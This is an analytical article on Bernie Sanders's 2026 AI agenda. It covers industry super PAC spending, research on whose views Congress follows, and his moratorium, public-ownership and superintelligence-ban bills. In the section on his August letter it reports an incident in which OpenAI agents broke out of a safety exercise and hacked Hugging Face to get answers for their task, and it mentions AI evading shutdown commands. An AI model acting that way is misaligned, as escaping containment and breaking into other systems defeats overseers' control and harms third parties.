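Members of Congress might also distrust the polls because Sanders cited them. He wanted Congress to pass laws he favored, whereas the researchers had nothing to gain from how New Mexico's legislators voted. Republicans have particular reason to be suspicious if populist messages about AI help Democrats win votes, as Blue Rose's tests suggest.

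Voters can see a public post, which may give it an advantage over a private report. Legislators can ignore a dashboard without consequence because nobody else knows about it, but if they ignore a widely known majority, they might have to explain that to constituents, an opponent or a local reporter. Sanders could create that pressure if his figures reached enough people, but the May post got so little coverage that few members of Congress can have felt any.

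## AI money in politics and whose views Congress follows

In an April 2026 Wall Street Journal essay, Sanders wrote that Congress had taken no meaningful action on AI because the industry had spent over $185 million to ensure that "government does nothing to protect the American people". His May post made a similar accusation without the figure.

The sum roughly matches what AI companies and their investors had raised or promised for the midterm elections. But they had not yet spent most of it, and part of it came from a group that wants more regulation.

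### What the $185 million included

Sanders gave no source or breakdown for his figure, but a similar one was circulating before the essay came out. A blog post from 16 March, *Silicon Valley Is Spending $185M to Buy an AI Congress* (2026), totaled election filings and announced commitments at $175 million to $185 million. The two largest items were $125 million raised by Leading the Future, a network that opposes strict AI rules, and $50 million pledged by Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stricter ones. Barrientos, in *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms*, attributes "more than $185 million" to the Washington Post and describes it as campaign money from AI companies with rival aims. Sanders may have used neither source, but both totals seem to include money from supporters of regulation.

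He could have reached a similar total by counting only the other side. Futurism reported that a super PAC backed by Meta aimed to spend $65 million on state-level candidates. Together with Leading the Future's $125 million, that makes $190 million. But this money had been raised or planned, not spent, and about a third of it was meant for state politics rather than Congress.

Recorded spending was much lower than $185 million. Two months after the essay, an online tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), had counted $47.1 million in independent expenditures, which is money that groups spend for or against candidates without coordinating with a campaign. Barrientos also cites $50.9 million in lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia, as counted by the reform group Issue One. The two add up to $98 million, which includes lobbying on subjects other than AI and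 $18.9 million from Public First's network. The true total is higher, because nonprofits can run issue ads without reporting everything they spend, but nothing on record brings it close to $185 million.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), published in late September, is a useful check on Sanders's figure because the group shares his view that big donors drown out the public. It counted over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups tied to the industry. That total is slightly lower than Sanders's, even though it was published five months after his post and includes donations to both sides.

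### Who gave the money

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, and it has one super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Its largest donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each and the Brockmans gave $25 million together, for a total of $75 million. Citation Needed, a site run by the technology critic Molly White, put the total raised by the network's three super PACs at $75.8 million in July. Sanders's phrase "a handful of billionaires" is hardly an exaggeration here, since those four people gave nearly all of the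 money.

The network itself reports a larger total, saying in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). NOTUS explains that such totals also cover nonprofit groups, including Build American AI, which doesn't have to disclose its donors. They may also include promised donations. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, but they never gave the second half. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI staff in June that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible about the distraction the group had caused.

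Public First formed to counter Leading the Future. It supports stronger safeguards and also has a super PAC for each party. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, the AI company Anthropic is the network's main funder, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to the network's nonprofit arm on the condition that the money not go toward elections.

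That condition makes it harder to tell who paid for Public First's campaign ads. By July its super PACs had reported raising $9.2 million and spending $20.8 million. Filing dates may explain some of the gap, but Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, and Anthropic was the only one it had disclosed by February, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Critics suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would help its business, according to Citation Needed.

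The table combines Citation Needed's figures for the two large networks with the figures for Meta given above.

| Network | Aim | Main donors | Raised or planned | Spent on federal races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and one national rulebook | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | $75.8 million by July | $24.7 million by July |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic, Amodei | $9.2 million by July | $20.8 million by July |
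| Meta's committees | AI-friendly candidates, mostly in the states | Meta | $65 million planned | $1.9 million by 22 June |

Public First accounted for 46% of what the two large networks had spent by July. The federal figures include little of Meta's spending because the company was active mainly in state politics. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) mentions Meta's super PACs in Texas and California and another it backs with Google.

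By the end of the campaign, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Sataua. Leading the Future probably spent about $35 million of that, counting its July total and the roughly $10 million it spent on the general election. The cryptocurrency industry spent $170 million, more than twice as much as all the AI groups combined, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

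### Where the money won and lost

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires large AI developers to disclose safety incidents. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Fortune (2026) puts total support for him from pro-safety super PACs at $19 million.

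Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. The result was not much of a victory for Leading the Future, because Lasher had co-sponsored the same law (WYSU, 2026) and promised to pursue the same kind of regulation in Congress. In October, Lasher endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Public First lost despite outspending its rival by almost two to one. The attacks may have cost Bores the seat, but Lasher was a strong candidate with experience in city politics, and nobody knows how the vote would have gone without the ads.

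Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on Bores's race. They then became much more cautious, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

Some of the results in November were as follows:

| Race | AI-linked spending | Result |
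|---|---|---|
| Senate, South Carolina | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from American Mission and Building the Future | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Senate, Nebraska | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), from Public First's network | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| House, Florida's 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D), from Leading the Future's network; $857,000 for Scott Singer (R), from Public First's | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
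| House, Montana's 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R), from Leading the Future's network | Flint conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |

In South Carolina, the money became an issue. Building the Future is a super PAC that supports data centers, and Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes the race as the industry's largest bet on a competitive seat that autumn. Still, most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost, which suggests that party mattered more than AI money. The two networks also don't align neatly with the parties. In Florida, the network that opposes strict rules backed the Democrat, and its rival backed the Republican.

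White explains why the networks' many wins are misleading. Super PACs give small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which earns goodwill and raises the group's success rate. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modeled itself, claimed to have backed the winner in about 92% of its races. White counted 74 wins in 74 races where its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 in 18 competitive ones. A group with no influence would win the same 74 races and about half of the competitive ones, for a total of 83 wins out of 92, or 90%.

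Leading the Future also spent money on people who disagreed with it. Hashim and Irwin report that it spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a House Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Stan recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Fear and lobbying

Money could influence Congress even if it doesn't decide elections. A member who watched a super PAC spend $8 million against Bores might quietly drop an AI bill to avoid the same treatment. Sanders has also argued that campaign spending by large technology companies intimidates many lawmakers into silence, according to Common Dreams's report on the April essay. After losing, Bores said the donors had tried to make people afraid to stand up to them but had learned how ready people were to push back.

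The content of the ads fits this explanation. Many never mention AI and instead discuss subjects such as immigration or the cost of living (The Nation, 2026). Voters learn nothing about AI policy from these ads, but politicians can look up who paid for them. Leaving AI out of the ads also weakens any claim that a winning candidate has a mandate for light regulation.

Lobbying is less visible than election spending, and it continues between elections. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, reported working on AI at least once in 2025. Their number had grown by nearly 170% in three years, and the number working on data centers by nearly 500%. OpenAI spent $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and almost as much in the first half of 2025, according to the Brennan Center.

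The count of 3,500 includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI even once, for clients from almost every sector of the economy, so it doesn't measure opposition to regulation. Lobbyists for a hospital group asking for clearer rules on medical AI would count, and so would those for a nonprofit that wants a moratorium. But companies have more money for permanent staff in Washington than most of their critics do, and lobbyists can affect details of a bill that no pollster would ask about.

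The strongest circumstantial evidence for Sanders's claim concerns the president. Campaign Legal Center reports that AI companies joined other industries in giving millions to Trump's inauguration. Trump revoked Biden's AI safety requirements on his first day in office, and his administration later published a plan for the industry with more than 90 federal actions. But the Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's main AI order in July 2024, months before those donations, so the money can't have been the original reason for the repeal, though it may have influenced what came afterward.

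### Billionaires who want more oversight

Sanders's contrast between the American people and "the billionaires" became harder to maintain during 2026. In late September, Trump was resisting calls for more government oversight of AI, which put him at odds with Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, according to *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press article in Fortune. If Congress had done what these three asked, it would have moved toward more regulation.

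Sanders's essay contains the same difficulty. He lists Musk among the billionaires investing in AI to expand their wealth and power, then cites him as one of more than 1,000 people who called in 2023 for a six-month pause. Both can be true, since someone can think a technology is dangerous and still want to own it.

Executives also commit to little when they call for oversight in general terms. The Associated Press article doesn't specify which rules the three executives wanted, and a company can support "regulation" while its lobbyists weaken a particular bill. An established company may welcome rules if it can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't. The executives' statements therefore don't prove they would accept the laws Sanders wants, but they do contradict the idea that the whole industry wants the government to do nothing.

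The companies were also divided. OpenAI said in June that no outside political group spoke for it, although its president had given $25 million to one. Stan reports in the article on Brockman that in July some OpenAI employees promised a total of over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future. Ron Conway, another early donor to Leading the Future, came to regret giving it money, according to a colleague whom Hashim and Irwin cite.

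Sanders ends his essay by writing that the American people must decide the future of AI, and he objects to billionaires rushing ahead "without democratic input or accountability". By that standard, the owners of AI companies shouldn't choose the rules, whether they want strict ones or none. Someone can therefore consistently object to both Andreessen paying to block a law and Anthropic paying to promote one.

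This is a better argument than the one about the $185 million, but its point is that rich people have too much influence over the decision, whatever outcome they want. Showing that Congress listens to billionaires instead of the public would require evidence that billionaires usually win when the two disagree.

### The Gilens and Page study

The best-known evidence on whose views Congress follows comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking a national sample whether it favored a specific change in federal policy, and checked whether the government made that change within four years.

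For every question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and those at the 90th percentile, who earn more than nine-tenths of the population. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups, mostly business lobbies but also unions and membership organizations, and combined these positions into a score that was positive when more groups favored the change than opposed it.

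Taken separately, middle-income opinion, affluent opinion and interest groups' positions each predicted which policy changes happened. But when Gilens and Page put all three into one statistical model, which estimates the effect of each while holding the other two constant, the effect of middle-income opinion almost vanished. Its coefficient was 0.03, compared with 0.76 for affluent opinion and 0.56 for interest groups. When a fifth of affluent people favored a change, the government adopted it about 18% of the time. When four-fifths did, the rate was about 45%.

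A later analysis of the same data complicates this apparent support for Sanders. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) compared the views of middle-income and affluent majorities. The two majorities agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions, or about 90%. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. With so few questions, the margin of error on the 53% is about 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split.

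Peter Enns argued in 2015 that if two groups want nearly the same things, a government that follows only one of them will still give the other most of what it wants. The overlap also makes it hard to tell from a statistical model which group the government is following.

Gilens replied that this is "democracy by coincidence". Middle-income people get what they want when the affluent happen to agree with them, which is not the same as having influence. In an earlier book, *Affluence and Influence*, Gilens had found that when the two groups' views differed substantially, policy followed the affluent and bore little relation to what middle-income people wanted.

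The two sides reached different answers partly because they measured different things. Branham and colleagues compared which side the majority of each group took, regardless of the majority's size. If 85% of middle-income people and 52% of the affluent favor a bill, they count that as agreement, even though weak support among the affluent might be why the bill fails. Gilens and Page's model uses the size of the majorities, so it can pick up such cases, but it depends more on precise estimates of opinion in two groups that mostly think alike. Its three measures together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so much of what determines policy is outside the model.

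### What the study means for AI

Neither side of this debate studied billionaires. The affluent people in the data had household incomes of around $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Gilens and Page argued that these people's views are a reasonable guide to those of much richer people, but surveys rarely reach enough billionaires to check. The data also end in 2002, eight years before the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision opened the way for super PACs, so the influence of large donors could have grown since then.

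Applying the study to AI requires knowing whether affluent Americans disagree with everyone else about it. The May Economist/YouGov poll found that people with family incomes above $50,000 were somewhat less worried about AI and jobs, but that group is far too broad to represent the affluent. If the top tenth by income wants safety rules as much as the middle does, AI regulation is one of the many issues on which the two groups agree, and the study gives no reason to blame the affluent for delays.

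The interest groups fit Sanders's argument better. In the study, they had an effect even when public opinion was held constant, and lobbies usually have more at stake in a specific bill than the average rich person does. On AI, though, some of the money and lobbying supports regulation, so the groups would partly cancel each other out in a score like the one Gilens and Page used.

Their data also suggest a less sinister explanation for Congress's inaction, which is that American laws are hard to change. Even when 80% of the public favored a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. A minority can stop a bill at many points, and doing nothing is the default. A popular AI bill could therefore easily stall without any billionaire intervening, although donors who want no new rules benefit from this difficulty.

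### What spending records can and can't prove

Election filings show who gave to a super PAC, how much, and which candidates it supported or attacked. They are good evidence that a few people tried to influence the next Congress, but they are incomplete. Donors can give to a nonprofit that doesn't name them, and payments can be hard to trace. In May, Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission alleging that Think Big and American Mission had hidden whom they were paying. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), the complaint alleges that each sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations, which were registered on the same day and listed mail centers as their addresses.

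Even complete records couldn't show that a donation changed a vote. Donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them, so a senator who takes AI money and then votes against an AI bill might have voted the same way without it. Intimidation is even harder to detect, because there is no record of the bills that lawmakers were too afraid to write. Researchers also can't randomly assign legislators to face an $8 million attack campaign, the way they randomly assigned legislators in New Mexico to receive poll results.

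A researcher could instead compare lawmakers' behavior before and after the spending began. If Leading the Future's campaign against Bores frightened other lawmakers, state legislators in districts where the network was active should have sponsored fewer AI bills after June 2026 than similar legislators elsewhere. The most visible case so far suggests otherwise. After the industry spent millions against a colleague over a law they had both supported, Lasher promised to seek similar rules in Congress.

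## Sanders's bills, the objections to them and what Congress did

As quoted in the press, Sanders's May post doesn't specify how Congress should regulate AI, but his other proposals do. In October 2025 he proposed shorter hours and company shares for workers. In March 2026 he proposed halting data center construction, in June putting half of the largest AI companies into public hands, and in September permanently banning superintelligence.

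### The report on 97 million jobs

In *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), Sanders's minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee estimated that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years, including 47% of the jobs held by truck drivers, 64% of those held by accountants and 89% of those held by people who serve fast food.

The estimate came from ChatGPT. The staff took 15,638 work tasks from O*NET, a federal database of what people do in each occupation. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rate how far AI and machines could automate each task in the next ten years: not at all, with a human involved, partly, or fully. They combined the ratings for each of 774 occupations, counting core tasks twice as much as supplemental ones, and converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people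 in the occupation in 2023 to get the number of jobs lost.

The conversion from tasks to jobs is the weakest step, and the method section gives no formula for it. In the staff's table, 40% of registered nurses, or 1.3 million people, lose their jobs. But if software took over 40% of a nurse's tasks, such as keeping records, patients would still need the rest, and a hospital ward would still need someone there all night. Similarly, an accounting firm whose staff work faster could take on more clients instead of firing people.

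The ratings are guesses by GPT-4.1, a language model. The method section describes no comparison with human raters or with earlier waves of automation. GPT-4.1 is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so its guesses about 2035 could as easily be too cautious as too bold.

Another objection is that the 97 million leaves out new jobs. The staff anticipated this and cited research from MIT and Boston University which found that automation had destroyed jobs faster than it created them between 1987 and 2016. They also argued that AI could take the new jobs. A laid-off factory worker can't retrain as a programmer if AI also does the programming. This is a reasonable worry about AI, but the 97 million is still a gross figure.

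The staff acknowledged much of this, writing that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and calling the estimate one potential future. A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, credits the figures to "a ChatGPT-based model" but leaves out those warnings. The May post similarly presented a worry as a prediction when it cited the 77%.

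The policies in the October 2025 report concern work and ownership, and would mostly regulate employers. They include a 32-hour week without loss of pay, a "robot tax" on large corporations, and requirements that large companies give workers at least 20% of their stock and let them elect 45% of the board. The staff also wanted companies to report when layoffs are due to automation, which would provide better evidence of job losses than ChatGPT's answers. None of the proposals would have required safety testing of AI models.

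### The data center moratorium

Late in 2025, Sanders became the first member of Congress to back a moratorium on new data centers, according to Axios. Most Democrats whom reporters asked at the time rejected the idea. In early 2026 he repeated the call at Stanford University, beside Ro Khanna, a progressive Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in the House. Khanna wanted to "steer" AI instead, by letting data centers grow with an emphasis on renewable energy and efficient water use, as Gambino reported in *‘Slow this thing down’*.

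Sanders introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, on 25 March. The bill covers any data center that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack, both of which are typical of AI work. Twenty megawatts could power about 1,000 racks at 20 kilowatts each, ignoring the power that cooling needs. Connected sites under the same owner count as one, so a company couldn't avoid the limit by splitting a large project into small buildings.

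Construction would stop on the day the bill became law, even where builders had already started, and so would upgrades to existing AI data centers. The halt would last until Congress had passed one or more laws that met all of these conditions:

- Federal officials review and approve AI products before release.
- Workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent job displacement and spread the companies' wealth.
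- New data centers don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive government subsidies. They create union jobs, and the communities they affect can reject them.
- The new law expressly ends the moratorium.

These conditions are demanding. Under a strict reading, a data center that gets any of its electricity from gas would fail the climate condition, because it worsens climate change a little. The bill also requires policies "to prevent job displacement", but The New Republic reported after interviewing Sanders that he was not calling for a policy under which no American would lose a job to AI. He may have meant policies that reduce displacement.

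Journalists criticized the bill heavily. The Washington Post's editorial board called it Sanders's "dumbest idea", and a guest essay in the New York Times described it as a halt lasting until lawmakers had made sure AI didn't threaten "the future of humanity". A blog post, *Writers Keep Trashing Sanders’s Data Center Bill*, collects these attacks and replies that passing any one of eight realistic laws would end the moratorium. This is wrong because the bill joins its conditions with "and", so a single law would be enough only if it covered all eight. The New York Times essay was closer to the text, although the bill calls for a federal review aimed at protecting humanity's future, not proof that the future is safe.

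Congress could lift the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, because a later law can repeal an earlier one. But repeal takes votes in both chambers and normally the president's signature. Gridlock now benefits AI companies, which can build while Congress argues, but under the bill they would have to wait.

The blog post makes a better point about the bill's reporting rules, which would require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and jobs. Congress could pass that part without the moratorium, and the reports would help settle local disputes about how data centers affect their neighbors.

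### Sanders's answer on China

The most common objection was that China would keep building. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, called the bill "China First", and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, used the word "idiocy", according to BeInCrypto. An article in the socialist magazine Jacobin objected that a halt in the United States would only push the pollution overseas.

To address this objection, Sanders's bill would ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), his office presented the ban as a way to stop a global race to build an AI "that destroys the planet".

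The export ban partly addresses the objection, because American companies design most of the best AI chips and losing access to them would slow other countries' data centers. The ban wouldn't stop China from using chips it already has or makes itself. It would also affect American allies, since few if any countries require both government approval of AI products and union jobs at data centers. An ally that wanted the chips would have to copy much of Sanders's program or find another supplier.

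The statements Sanders quotes in the bill's findings also give his critics some support. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would back a pause if he knew other countries and companies had paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic favored trying to slow down if other countries did. Both were describing an international agreement, and S. 4214 would have halted American construction without one.

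A moratorium on data center construction would slow AI only indirectly, because companies could keep training models in their existing data centers and find ways to do more with the same chips. Sanders's office called the bill a pause "to the development of AI", which goes further than its text.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's history (2026) shows no further action there. A House version followed on 24 June. Its cosponsors include James McGovern of Massachusetts and Rashida Tlaib of Michigan (U.S. House, 2026). Sanders seems to have expected little more, since The New Republic described his immediate goal as starting a conversation.

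Moratoriums on data centers did much better outside Washington. More than 100 communities had passed local ones by March, according to Sanders's office, and New York State later passed a one-year halt on the largest data centers, Axios reported. Opposition to data centers predated Sanders's bill, so he can't take credit for all of these measures. A local halt is also easier to support than S. 4214, because residents can block one project over noise or water without demanding a national law on AI safety.

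### A public fund that owns half

About two weeks after the May post, Sanders proposed making the public a part-owner of the industry. Under the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, the largest AI companies would give 50% of their stock to a public fund as a one-time tax. The fund would have voting rights and seats on the companies' boards, as Gioino (2026) explained in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*. Sanders estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026).

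Paying $1,000 to about 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year, or nearly 5% of $7 trillion. Companies that are spending heavily to grow seldom pay dividends on that scale, so the fund would probably have to sell some of its shares. Its value would also fall with the stock market, and a fund holding only AI companies would be riskier than one holding thousands of different businesses.

Sanders considers control more important than the payments. He told NPR in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that if billionaires wanted to do something harmful, the public's representatives could tell them "sorry, you can't do that". Half of the votes could block a decision but not force one through, so the proposal would work better for stopping a dangerous product than for making a company spend more on safety.

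One policy analyst called the idea "nutty", and others told Beecher Local that it would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The second objection is more substantial, because a founder who expects to lose half of a company once it grows large has good reason to start it in another country.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised two further objections, which Gioino calls legitimate. One is that Norway and Alaska built their funds from oil the government already owned, whereas Sanders would take shares from private investors. Sanders replies that AI companies built their models from books, songs, code and conversations without paying the people who produced them. That is an argument for compensation, but the books and songs belonged to their authors, not the government. He would need to explain why everyone should be paid equally, including people whose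 work the companies never used.

Cato also objects that a government can't neutrally regulate a company it half owns. Gioino points out that government stakes are no longer unusual, since the Trump administration has them in about 20 companies by Cato's contested count, but those stakes create the same conflict of interest. Sanders's plan would extend the conflict to voters, because a safety rule that lowered the companies' share prices could also lower everyone's check. Elizabeth Warren's rival proposal, a tax on AI to help displaced workers, would raise money without making the government a shareholder.

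Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the idea privately with Sanders in June and "was not enthusiastic", Sanders told NPR. Asked whether the bill could become law, Sanders said it could if Americans elected different people.

### From a letter to a ban

On 10 August, Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asking them to pause AI development voluntarily. He warned that if they didn't, he and his Senate colleagues would act. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* called such action unlikely in that Congress.

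The letter called on the companies to keep their promises. Meta and OpenAI had written that they would stop development if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders argued that this point had come. All three companies had reported incidents in which their AI systems escaped control. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026) describes one in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment.

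The promises were conditional, and each company decides for itself whether it has met the condition. A company that pauses alone also risks losing customers and staff to one that doesn't, which is a good reason to prefer a law to voluntary promises. Still, the companies slowed down a little. OpenAI delayed its Astra model that month, and Altman later announced that the company had temporarily paused some training. Many others besides Sanders urged caution, including more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies who wanted the government to support an international effort to pace development.

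On 3 September, Sanders and Greg Casar announced the bill Sanders had threatened, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Sanders's office compared to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

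The bill's effect depends on its definition of superintelligence, which is broader than its name suggests. In their summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, give two tests, and a system that meets either one counts:

- Its capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or someone could easily modify it so that they do.
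- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

Sanders described superintelligence on X as "an artificial mind smarter than any human". The first test is much easier to meet, since a system that matched people at many tasks would pass. Most researchers would call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI), not superintelligence. OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI, Walker reported. If Brockman was right, the permanent ban could apply to a product already on sale, and the new department would have to supervise its destruction.

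Much would depend on how officials interpreted "human cognitive performance" and "a broad range", since they could compare AI with an average adult or with the best expert in each field. This uncertainty also makes it harder to interpret the September poll in which 68% of likely voters favored the bill, because many of them may have imagined AI far more capable than existing chatbots.

The second test is closer to what people fear, but regulators can't safely check whether a system could overthrow a government by letting it try. They would have to infer the danger from smaller tests, such as whether the system evades shutdown commands or hacks into computers without permission. The summary lists both among the dangerous capabilities that the department would have developers remove.

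Sanders had been moving toward this position for some time. The findings in his March bill cite AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. They also quote a statement Hinton signed calling for a prohibition on superintelligence "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. Sanders went further than that statement by making his ban permanent, and the summary includes no exception for proven safety.

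### Support and criticism

Some AI company employees endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe", Fortune reported. Such employees know the technology well and have something to lose by criticizing their employers, but because they volunteered their support, their statements don't show how common the view is among their colleagues. The 1,200 people who signed the letter asked for less than a ban.

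Critics of "doomers" (people who fear that AI could end humanity) argue that such warnings help advertise the industry's products and distract from harms that are already happening. This criticism partly applies to Sanders's choice of sources, because the March bill quotes AI executives at length and gives their net worth. It applies less to his program as a whole, which began with jobs and also covers electricity bills and wages. A law requiring approval before deployment could also be used against ordinary harms.

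Other countries could continue, as they could under the moratorium. The September bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, backed by export controls. That is closer to what Hassabis and Amodei had asked for than the March bill was. But according to the bill's summary, the ban at home doesn't depend on other countries agreeing, so American companies would have to stop first.

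Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates for president in 2028 whether they supported Sanders's call to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", and only one answered directly. About half didn't reply, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg. None endorsed a halt, and almost none criticized the idea. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to objecting when he said "A pause is fine — but then what?"

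Others replied about data centers instead. Mark Kelly's spokesperson opposed building them in communities that don't want them, and Chris Van Hollen's and Cory Booker's teams cited a bill to make data centers pay for their own energy. Khanna, who had declined at Stanford to support a moratorium, now favored a pause in three states. Even Ocasio-Cortez, who leads the moratorium bill in the House, declined through her chief of staff to comment on halting the technology itself. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, suspected the candidates were waiting for the November elections.

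Their silence is understandable, because mandatory safety standards are more popular than a ban in the polls. A candidate who supported standards could agree with most voters without taking Sanders's side or attacking him. Two governors did roughly that in September. Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Newsom ordered California officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies.

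### Preemption and the White House

While Sanders was asking for federal rules, the Trump administration and many Republicans were trying to stop the states from making their own. Supporters of this approach, called preemption, argue that companies can't sensibly follow 50 different sets of rules for the same model. Opponents reply that blocking state rules without a federal law in place leaves no rules.

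In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to curb those laws without Congress. His AI Action Plan called for withholding AI-related federal funding from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, according to the Senate HELP Committee minority staff. In December 2025, he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down or Congress overrode them.

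Trump's position on federal rules was less consistent. His administration had asked Congress for national rules in the spring of 2026, but by September he was resisting calls for more oversight. Lawmakers could not be sure what kind of bill he would sign.

### Rival bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced dozens of other AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). On 4 June, two weeks after reports of Sanders's post, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of a Great American AI Act. The draft was the most detailed attempt at a compromise, and combined federal duties for large developers with a three-year ban on certain state laws.

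The draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year. The draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

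House Democrats rejected the compromise within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the compromise did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Tech Times headline may overstate the effect on consumers, though. Law360 describes a bar on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", which could leave room for state laws about how businesses use AI, such as in hiring or advertising.

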